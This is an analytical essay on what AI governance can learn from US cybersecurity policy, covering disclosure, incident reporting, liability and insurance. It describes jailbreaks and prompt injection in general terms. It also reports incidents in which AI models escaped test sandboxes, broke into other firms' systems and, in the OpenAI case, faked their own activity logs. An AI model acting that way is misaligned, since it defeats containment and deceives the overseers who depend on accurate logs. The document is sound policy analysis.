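# Lessons from cybersecurity policy for AI governance and careers in it

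## Why look to cybersecurity policy for lessons about AI governance?

Cybersecurity policy consists of the laws, executive orders, standards and agencies that governments use to try to protect computers, networks and data from attack and breakdown. In the United States it goes back about forty years. AI governance is much younger, and the people who work on it often look to older fields for guidance. Cybersecurity is an obvious choice because it also concerns software that private companies build, change quickly and understand better than any regulator does.

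One of the two forms of the argument is that cybersecurity offers a model to copy. Mitchell reported in *National security group points to cyber risk management as model* (2023) that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, recommended cyber risk management as a guide to regulating frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lisa Thee, a commissioner at the Global Council for Responsible AI, made a similar case in Help Net Security's *Be a good AI ancestor* (2026), subtitled "Cybersecurity already gave us the playbook".

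In the other form, cybersecurity is a record of mistakes to avoid. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a full version of the history. Engineers designed the internet's protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were already writing about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a program that a Cornell student, Robert Tappan Morris, had written to count the machines on the network spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but nobody rebuilt the network, and by the time it became commercial its weaknesses were too deep to remove. The lesson for AI is to build safety in while the design can still change. Others draw more pessimistic lessons. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls security standards (published requirements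 for assessing a product or organisation) "at best a partial success", and Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, treat cyber insurance as a warning.

The same argument can treat cybersecurity as a source of both mistakes to avoid and institutions to learn from. In *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes*, Ivezic (2026) argues that AI safety is roughly where the security industry was in 2001. He also thinks that industry went on to build institutions worth having, such as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Under this practice, people who find a weakness report it privately to whoever can fix it and publish it after an agreed time. Ivezic concedes that these institutions often fail, but says they ended vendors' monopoly on judging their own products. An opinion writer in the Washington Examiner, however, rejects the idea that early internet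 policy left "mistakes" for AI policy to avoid.

### US cybersecurity policy in outline

Three Congressional Research Service papers cover most of the chronology: *HSA@20 Episode Companion* (2023), *Cybersecurity* (2018) and *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025).

| Year | Instrument | What it did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Made breaking into computers a federal crime |
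| 1998 | Presidential Decision Directive 63 | Led critical industries to set up centres for sharing information on threats |
| 2002 | Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), revised in 2014 | Required federal agencies to run security programmes and report on them |
| 2002 | California's breach notification law | Required companies to tell people about leaks of their personal data |
| 2003 | National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace | Set out the first national strategy |
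| 2014 | Cybersecurity Enhancement Act | Backed a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| 2015 | The 2015 information-sharing law | Created programmes for sharing threat information beyond the federal government |
| 2018 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act | Turned part of the Department of Homeland Security into CISA, the agency that manages national cyber risk |
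| 2021 | National Defense Authorization Act | Created a National Cyber Director in the White House |
| 2022 | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Told CISA to write rules for incident reporting, that is, for telling the government about harmful events |
| 2025 | Executive Orders 14144 (January) and 14306 (June) | Required government software suppliers to attest to secure development, then dropped the requirement |
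| 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Ordered classified tests of frontier models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for government access before release |

US cybersecurity policy has changed direction more than once. Two decades ago, according to the Congressional Research Service, Washington mostly encouraged companies to act voluntarily. The Biden administration tried to move the burden of security from the companies that use software to the companies that sell it. The Trump administration then handed much of it back to industry. Anyone proposing to copy cybersecurity policy therefore needs to specify which period's policy they mean. Even CSC 2.0 (2025), the successor to a commission whose recommendations shaped several cybersecurity laws, judged that technology was evolving faster than federal efforts to secure it.

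### Do constraints produce better security?

The most optimistic statement of the "model" form is *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, a short essay by Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, and Afua Bruce, a writer on technology policy (Stewart Gloster and Bruce, 2025). They wrote it in July 2025, just after the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state rules would stifle innovation. Stewart Gloster and Bruce answer that cybersecurity developed amid attackers, sprawling systems and fragmented rules, and that these constraints drove engineers to invent better methods.

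Their main example is zero trust architecture. Older network security let anyone who got inside the network move about freely. Under zero trust, being inside gives a user no special access. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the NIST guidance on the subject, describes how this works. When a user asks for a particular file or service, one component decides whether to allow it, based on who is asking, the state of the device and other circumstances. A second component then opens or refuses the connection. Permission for one resource does not carry over to the next. The guidance compares the older design to an airport where everyone who has passed a single checkpoint counts as safe. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate.

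Stewart Gloster and Bruce credit FISMA and California's breach notification law with moving security "from afterthought to design priority". They say that such laws, including the California Consumer Privacy Act and New York's cybersecurity rules for financial firms, set "floors (not ceilings)" that companies met and often exceeded. They want the same arrangement for AI, with states free to act and a federal baseline to reduce the worst inconsistencies among state laws. They also report that, in their experience, engineers prefer clear rules to endless ambiguity.

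"Constraint" here covers both attackers and laws, and the history of zero trust points mostly to attackers. Rose and colleagues trace the idea to a Defense Department design and to the Jericho Forum, a group that was publicising it by 2004, and they present it as a response to remote workers, personal devices and cloud computing. In *Zero Trust at 15*, Kindervag (2025) says he introduced the model while he was an analyst at Forrester Research, a decade before the NIST guidance. Google began its version in 2009 after the Operation Aurora attacks, according to TechTarget's *The history and evolution of zero-trust security*. Government contributed through the Defense Department's early work and later through guidance and purchasing, which Stewart Gloster and Bruce do mention. But the guidance and purchasing helped spread an existing idea, and adoption has been slow. In 2025 the Government Accountability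 Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that four major Defense Department IT programmes still had no plan to adopt zero trust by the 2027 deadline.

The essay also offers no measure of security outcomes, and the measures that exist tend to weaken its case. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) describes agencies' implementation of FISMA as "mostly ineffective". In fiscal 2022, inspectors general rated the security programmes of 15 out of 23 civilian agencies ineffective, though those ratings don't count break-ins, and federal systems might have been even worse without the law. On breach notification, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti noted in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011) that nobody had yet measured the effect on identity theft, nine years after California acted, and set out to measure it. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still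 treats the laws' effectiveness as "far from settled". The California Consumer Privacy Act is mainly a privacy law, and Stewart Gloster and Bruce credit it with making companies face "data rights", which is not the same as making them harder to hack.

Microsoft may be a better example for their thesis. Between 1999 and 2004, a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, caused losses of more than $250 billion in 2025 dollars, according to an estimate Healey cites in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026). Many of the worst worms exploited Microsoft's software. Companies and policymakers pressed Microsoft to change, and 8,500 of its employees stopped work on new Windows features for two months of security training. Healey, who led a bank's response to several of the worms, credits the resulting changes with reducing vulnerability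 across the whole system. The pressure worked, but it came from angry customers as well as government, and not from any instrument in the table above.

### Vermeer's comparison and the encryption controls

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, is more cautious about borrowing lessons. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He considers how dangerous each was, whether it had both civilian and military uses, how hard it was to enter the field, and whether it involved physical things that a government could control. None is a perfect analogue, but nuclear governance offers useful lessons if AI proves very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, as does internet governance if its risks turn out to be minimal.

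The US government's attempt to control encryption is a cautionary tale for AI governance. Until the 1970s the government was almost the only user of encryption. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, and businesses began to need secure communication. The National Security Agency, which feared losing its ability to read foreign messages, tried and failed to stop funding for the research, then warned the organisers of a scientific symposium that the event would break arms-export rules. After a public row, it negotiated a limited review of research with universities, but the agreement did not last. For two decades the government classed encryption products as munitions and restricted exports of strong ones, while banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on encryption. In 1996 the National Academies concluded that wide use of cryptography did more good than harm, and within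 a few years legislation and court cases had largely dismantled the controls.

Vermeer thinks the export controls probably did limit the global spread of strong encryption. But motivated users, perhaps the ones the agency worried about most, got it anyway, and US firms lost sales abroad. To satisfy the rules, designers had also built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. These options remained after the rules ended, causing vulnerabilities that were still coming to light in 2015 and 2023. This is a problem for Stewart Gloster and Bruce's argument, because a government constraint on security technology made products less secure.

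Information is harder to control than physical things. Inspectors can monitor fissile material, weapons tests and missiles, but anyone can copy an algorithm, and American free-speech law put the government's right to restrict its publication in doubt. Model weights, the numbers a finished AI model is made of, can also be copied as a file. Vermeer therefore advises wariness towards any policy that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or weights. The analogy with encryption is strongest for models whose weights are already public. Training a frontier model takes large quantities of specialised chips, which give governments something physical to control that they never had with encryption, at least until ordinary hardware can train such models.

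Vermeer and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also give nearly opposite accounts of the internet's history. The California report says government missed its chance to build in security. Vermeer says the early internet may be a best case of public money combined with private leadership, and he declines to say that firmer government control would have done better. He invokes the Collingridge dilemma, which is that while a technology is young and easy to change, nobody can see which changes it needs, so telling governments to act early does not solve the problem.

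Comparison can still be useful. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concludes that analogies can help even across very different technologies, for example by showing which approaches failed. There is also a little quantitative evidence that failures recur. In one test in *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for policy analysis, a system identified the type of governance failure behind a case more accurately when given historical examples from outside AI (0.83, up from 0.75). The gain is modest, the dataset is small (57 cases in all), and the same remedy may not work each time a failure recurs.

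### Three subjects that share a vocabulary

Writers on AI and cybersecurity often slide between three subjects.

In ordinary security, a vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break its security. The term "AI flaw" is broader and means a condition in an AI system that leads to unsafe or unwanted behaviour, with or without an attacker. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, Dempsey discusses where the two overlap and remarks that AI is "late to the cybersecurity party".

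**AI that finds or exploits flaws in ordinary software** became the main subject of the debate in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking ability alarmed companies with early access to it (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, *The Next Mythos Moments*, 2026). Healey reports that within hours it had turned known vulnerabilities into eight distinct exploits, for well under $20,000. He adds that attackers' first confirmed use of a vulnerability now comes three hours after its disclosure, down from ten months five years ago, while organisations take 243 days on average to apply a patch. The executive order of June 2026 also concerns this kind of AI.

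**The security of AI companies** covers whether outsiders can steal a developer's model weights and whether its test environments keep a model contained. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under evaluation had gained access to other organisations' systems. Ivezic treats the episodes as failures of governance, and they involve all three subjects: capable hacking, poor containment and unwanted behaviour by a model. The remedies still differ, because a company could seal its test environment perfectly without changing the model's behaviour.

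Hacking with AI and break-ins at AI companies are already cybersecurity problems, so cybersecurity policy applies to them directly. The idea that AI governance can learn from cybersecurity by analogy is mainly about flaws in AI systems.

### Two tests for a lesson

Drawing a lesson for AI governance from a cybersecurity policy requires knowing whether the policy worked and whether AI shares the features that made it work or fail. A failed policy can still offer a lesson if the cause of its failure is also present in AI.

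Four features matter most. The first is whether there is an identifiable defect. The SQL Slammer worm of January 2003 exploited a particular vulnerability in Microsoft's software, which engineers could find, describe and check for afterwards. A language model that gives a dangerous answer to one phrasing of a question and a sound answer to another may have no single defect that engineers can locate. The second is whether someone can fix the defect. Healey's bank could patch its machines once it had disconnected from the internet. An AI developer can retrain a model, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has already published.

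Much of cybersecurity policy assumes that harm comes from an attacker, although the Congressional Research Service's *Legislating on Cybersecurity* (2024) points out that a computer glitch disrupted transport and commerce on a large scale in 2024. AI flaws can also hurt people without an attack, and in those cases there may be no adversary to keep the flaw secret from.

The last feature is usable data on harm. Without it, nobody can price a risk or tell whether a rule has reduced that risk. Cybersecurity still doesn't have much of this data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says the internet's insecurity costs the United States "millions of dollars" a year, but its next sentence puts consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

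## Can AI flaws and incidents be reported the way software vulnerabilities and hacks are?

Cybersecurity has separate systems for reporting weaknesses (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) and harm that has already happened (incident reporting). Researchers and companies have built the disclosure system over about thirty years, and it works fairly well. Mandatory incident reporting is newer, and the main US scheme still isn't running.

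### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds that an oddly formed request makes a company's server return other customers' files. She repeats the attack to confirm it, writes down the steps and sends them privately to the company. If the company ignores her, or if several companies use the same faulty code, she can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. An authorised organisation gives the vulnerability a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can identify it. Engineers write a patch, and on an agreed date the researcher and the company publish the details and customers install the patch. The secrecy protects users while the engineers work, and the agreed date stops the company from delaying indefinitely.

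Many companies also pay for valid reports through bug bounties. Some promise a safe harbour, which protects people from legal action if they meet stated conditions, such as testing in good faith. Laws can create safe harbours too. Safe harbours matter because probing someone else's computer can be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

There is decent evidence that disclosing software vulnerabilities helps. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which disclosure improved security and got companies to release patches much sooner. US civilian agencies must now have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on software manufacturers. Bug bounties bring in more reports, often for less than a company would spend on finding the bugs itself, according to research cited in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao,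 Li and Woods, 2025). However, researchers complain of slow replies and arguments over severity, and disclosure doesn't ensure that anyone installs the patch.

### Where an AI flaw breaks the sequence

Now suppose the researcher finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to give instructions it is supposed to refuse. She tries it ten times and it works four times. The company's engineers try it twice, get two refusals and close the report. With ordinary software, they could have followed her steps and seen the server fail. Longpre and colleagues point out that a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. Meta's policy excludes some AI reports because the behaviour "cannot consistently be reproduced".

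Statistics can solve part of this problem. The organisers of Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference, gave participants documents describing what a model was meant to do. Participants had to submit statistically valid evidence that it did something else, and an independent panel settled disputes.

Then she has to decide whom to tell. The same wording may work on several companies' models, and the company that runs the chatbot may be renting its model from another. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about existing reporting channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people post their jailbreaks on social media instead. Assigning the flaw a number is also awkward, because a developer can change a hosted model without users seeing a new version. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVE entries related to machine learning,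 though this presumably leaves out ordinary bugs in AI products.

The most serious difference between AI flaws and software vulnerabilities is that AI flaws are harder to fix. OpenAI has argued that model security issues are not standalone vulnerabilities "that can be fixed directly", and Google that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". Retraining the model or adding a filter makes the behaviour rarer, but a different wording may bring it back. Without a fix, there is no obvious date for publishing the flaw. Publishing early shows everyone how to exploit it, while keeping quiet leaves other developers with the same flaw and no warning. Hosted models have an advantage over ordinary software because every user gets an improvement as soon as the developer deploys it.

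Many AI flaws do not pose these difficulties. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email. If the instructions make an AI assistant forward private files, the company has a data leak, and it can restrict what the assistant can send regardless of how the model behaves. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has patched a flaw that let attackers use prompt injection to run their own code. Coordinated disclosure can handle cases like these with little change, but it struggles when the harm lies in what the model says.

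### What AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from product lists by the research firm Gartner. They found no reporting channel at 36 percent of the vendors, and only 18 percent explicitly addressed AI security. They classed 17 percent as proactive, meaning the vendor states which AI reports it wants, 44 percent as silent on AI, and 39 percent as restrictive. Most of the restrictive vendors, 96 of 103, had no channel for reports of any kind, and only seven explicitly turned AI reports away. Companies that make models did better than the rest, with just 8 percent lacking a channel and 48 percent addressing AI security.

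Where policies do name particular AI problems, vendors mostly accept the ones that resemble ordinary security failures:

| Problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
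| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

These counts are small, but they match the reasons vendors give. Some say the behaviour is expected or has no measurable effect on security. Piao and colleagues have some sympathy with this, since nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter. But discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41 percent of the publicly reported incidents they examined, and only 5 percent of vendors accepted vulnerability reports about them. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the first figure. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, take reports of AI problems through a separate channel that pays nothing.

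Legal protection is also uneven. A safe harbour appeared in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of those that didn't, so a researcher who probes the model of a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI will usually have no promise of legal protection. These figures cover only written policies, and companies may act on reports their policies don't address. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but the company still fixed the prompt injection.

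### One form for many recipients

FLARE-AI is meant to fix the reporting step. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The systems had little in common. OpenAI's bug bounty form had 7 fields, while one from MITRE, the nonprofit that oversees much of the CVE system, had 53. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

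The proposed replacement is an open-source web form that starts with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30. The software then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to several developers, agencies and incident databases at once. The system keeps no central copy.

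FLARE-AI takes its broad idea of a flaw from a 2025 paper on third-party disclosure by Longpre and others. It therefore accepts failures that involve no attacker, which many bug bounties exclude. Several of the organisations consulted have committed to connecting their own systems to it, but this does not commit them to acting on the reports they receive.

The form has had little testing so far. Security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and the designers then clarified the terms the researchers found confusing and added the options they said were missing. Nobody has yet measured whether the form produces more reports or faster repairs. It should save researchers a lot of duplicated work. But it doesn't help a developer deal with a flaw that has no patch, and sending the report of such a flaw to a dozen recipients makes a leak more likely.

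### CIRCIA's long delay

Incident reporting does not depend on having a patch. Someone only has to notice the harm and tell an authority, though the American experience suggests that even this is hard to organise.

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, after attacks involving the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline showed how much the government depended on voluntary reports. Operators of critical infrastructure will have to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and about ransomware payments within 24 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). Congress left CISA to define who must report and which incidents count as substantial. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations. Companies objected that this was far too many and that the rule would duplicate reports they already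 owed other regulators.

CISA missed its statutory deadline for a final rule on cyber incident reporting under CIRCIA, lost more time to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, and set a new target of September 2026. Late that month, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule around existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House budget office in October. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, described this as a last chance for lobbying. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November. Meanwhile, CISA was adding questions about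 attackers' techniques to its existing form.

More than four years after CIRCIA passed, nobody has had to file a report under it, so AI policymakers have no results to copy. They can still learn from the delay. Congress agreed on the deadlines quickly but left the definitions, which were the hard part, for later.

### The state AI laws

California put its definitions in the statute. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". O'Melveny, a law firm, lists four kinds:

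- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring

A catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, notes that the deadline is 24 hours instead of 15 days if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

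SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets the same 72-hour reporting deadline as CIRCIA.

| | CIRCIA | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | The organisation attacked | The frontier developer | The large frontier developer |
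| Trigger | A substantial cyber incident or a ransomware payment | One of four kinds of critical safety incident | A critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 72 hours, or 24 for payments | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours |
| Recipient | CISA | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What the public sees | Anonymised findings | An anonymised yearly report | A yearly report |

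California's reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the governor, the legislature and the federal government. The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027 under Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code. It could be nearly empty, given what happened in July 2026.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data, detected and shut down an intrusion in July, and announced the breach on 16 July. On 21 July OpenAI said publicly that its own models were responsible and had escaped a test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026). Hugging Face may not have learned who was responsible much earlier than the public did. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James,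 2026) relays a claim that OpenAI took that long to tell the company who was behind a hack on the weekend of 11 July. OpenAI says it also contacted law enforcement and other authorities (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

SB 53 did not require a report. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. No one had died or been injured. The fourth trigger, deceiving the developer, seems closer to applying, since the research nonprofit METR found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. But the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

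A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the incident wasn't reportable. CIRCIA would also be a poor fit, even with its rule in force. It requires victims to report because hackers won't report themselves. In this case, the victim knew only that someone had broken in, and the company whose models had done it was the one that could explain why. This is a good reason for AI laws to require developers to report, as California's and New York's do.

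The public depended on OpenAI's cooperation for what it did learn. The company let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but they agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had handled the problem. Their access covered 18 days from 26 June, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

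Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July incident if the governor had not vetoed it. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. That is fair, and the objections to CIRCIA show the problems with too broad a definition. But a model that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company is hardly a routine security incident. California could require developers to report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to outside systems, even if nobody is hurt and the developer was running a test.

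In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and twelve others (2026), calls SB 53 a critical first step but adds that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

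### What companies tell investors

US-listed companies already have to tell the public about some AI risks, because securities law requires them to disclose anything a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how much these disclosures reveal. They collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models, checked against human coders, to sort both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 of the incidents, they had filings from both before and after.

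In half of those cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not do so in its next filing. Disclosure depended heavily on who bore the harm. Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large. Before Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Alphabet had warned investors about that type of risk. It had not warned them about the type of harm that occurred when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. The matching is generous to companies, since a vague warning counts as disclosure. Even when Allmendinger and colleagues counted a warning about any AI harm, 26 percent of incidents had no matching disclosure. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents.

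Cybersecurity offers a warning for AI disclosure rules, because companies' disclosures of cyber risks to investors became less informative over time. Companies that disclosed these risks used to be more likely to suffer breaches later, but that link weakened after the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to list cyber risks whatever their exposure. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. Investor filings have a different purpose from safety reports to a regulator, so these figures can't show how SB 53 or the RAISE Act will perform.

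## Would liability, insurance and security standards make AI safer?

A company that has to report an accident doesn't necessarily have to pay for it. Many people who want safer AI therefore favor liability, because they think developers will take more care if their mistakes cost them money. Others would rather set security standards and test whether companies meet them. Cybersecurity's long record with both is not encouraging.

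### Why software makers rarely pay

Software liability is a software maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by defects in its product. In the United States it hardly exists for security failures. The licence that customers accept before using a program usually disclaims responsibility for its faults. When customers sue anyway, courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and the maker can argue that the hacker caused the harm. There is also no agreed standard for how careful a developer should be. Customers therefore bear most of the cost of insecure software, although the maker is usually the only one who can fix it.

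The Biden administration proposed to change this in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. It wanted a law that would stop powerful software companies from disclaiming all liability by contract, with a safe harbour for those that followed secure development practices. Congress had not passed such a law by the time Biden left office, and his successor soon dropped even the requirement that government suppliers attest to secure development.

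The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software, including AI, as a product, so people who suffer injury or property damage from a defect can claim compensation without proving negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. The Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 2027, sets security requirements for products with digital elements. But the European Commission withdrew a separate proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

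California also moved away from AI liability. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made some developers liable for harm from their models. Its successor, SB 53, limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) approve of the change in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. They think stricter liability would do little to make many kinds of AI system safer, while reporting rules would at least build up data on the risks.

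### How data breaches created an insurance industry

Their evidence starts with California's breach notification law of 2002. Once companies had to tell people about stolen personal data, those people began to sue. The lawsuits were often the largest direct cost of a breach. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 Ponemon Institute study in which the average breached firm spent $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers started selling cover for these costs, and the business grew into cyber insurance, which now also covers ransomware and regulatory investigations.

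Officials hoped insurers would do much of the work of a regulator. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. In theory, insurers would learn from past claims which precautions worked and offer discounts to customers who took them, as they do for buildings with sprinklers. They could also update their requirements every year, while a government might need years to pass one regulation. The market grew, but according to Schwarcz and Wolff it did little to improve customers' security.

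One of the three main reasons they give is poor data. Apart from breaches of personal data, companies rarely had to report incidents, and attackers changed tactics so often that old records were a poor guide to future losses. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers sometimes made the shortage worse. The lawyers they supplied after an incident didn't always want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because the victims' lawyers might use the record in court.

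Another reason is that inspecting a customer's security is expensive, so most insurers rely on questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and still have old accounts without it. An insurer that insisted on a thorough inspection would risk losing customers to one that didn't. Most therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, which gives customers little reason to improve their security. The security expert Adam Shostack argues in *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that insurers generally have little idea what leads to serious losses.

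Suppose a firm has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $50 million in a cyberattack, an expected loss of $500,000 a year. Spending $200,000 a year on a precaution would halve that chance and lower the expected loss by $250,000, so the precaution is worth taking overall. Whether the firm itself gains depends on who bears the loss. These invented figures leave out insurers' overheads and profits.

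| The firm's position | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $200,000 to the firm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully insured, premium based on risk | $250,000 | Yes |
| Fully insured, premium based on revenue | $0 | No |
| Premium based on revenue, firm pays the first $10 million of a loss | $50,000 | No |
| Uninsured, can pay the whole loss | $250,000 | Yes |
| Uninsured, goes bankrupt after losing $30 million | $150,000 | No |

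With a revenue-based premium, the firm would have to bear $40 million of the loss itself before the precaution broke even.

The third reason is that losses are correlated. A fire insurer can spread its customers across cities, but companies everywhere use Windows and Amazon's cloud services, so a single failure could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's customers. Insurers have asked the government to share the cost of such a catastrophe, without clear success. Many now exclude state-sponsored attacks and strictly limit how much cover they sell.

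### Does AI have the same problems?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to go the same way. Most data on AI accidents comes from voluntary public reports, and some victims will never know that AI was involved, for example when a hacker uses it to write malware. Assessing an AI system is probably harder than assessing a network, since experts agree on little beyond the general value of audits, transparency and testing. Because so many companies build on a handful of models, a fault in one could affect a large share of an insurer's customers. A 2025 Geneva Association assessment, cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, found that generative AI failed three of nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and was under strain on five more. The worst problem was that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether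 the claimed safeguards exist.

Schwarcz and Wolff concede that AI differs from cybersecurity in some ways that could help insurers. Many AI accidents involve no adversary, unlike most cyber incidents, so they should be easier to predict. Crashes of self-driving cars are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to give insurers good data. For years, a few insurers have also guaranteed the performance of narrow AI systems. But Schwarcz and Wolff think general-purpose AI changes too fast for past accidents to be a reliable guide to future ones. AI risk is also spread over many kinds of insurance policy, so insurers have fewer chances to build up expertise in it.

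They want governments to adopt ex ante regulation, meaning rules that require precautions before harm occurs, and to start now by requiring companies to report AI harms and carry out audits and tests. They point out that Congress passed CIRCIA twenty years after California passed its breach law, and spent much of that time hoping insurers would collect data on cyber incidents.

This is a stronger argument against relying on insurers than for relying on regulators. Schwarcz and Wolff admit that regulators will also struggle to decide which safeguards to require. Neither CIRCIA nor FISMA has gone well so far.

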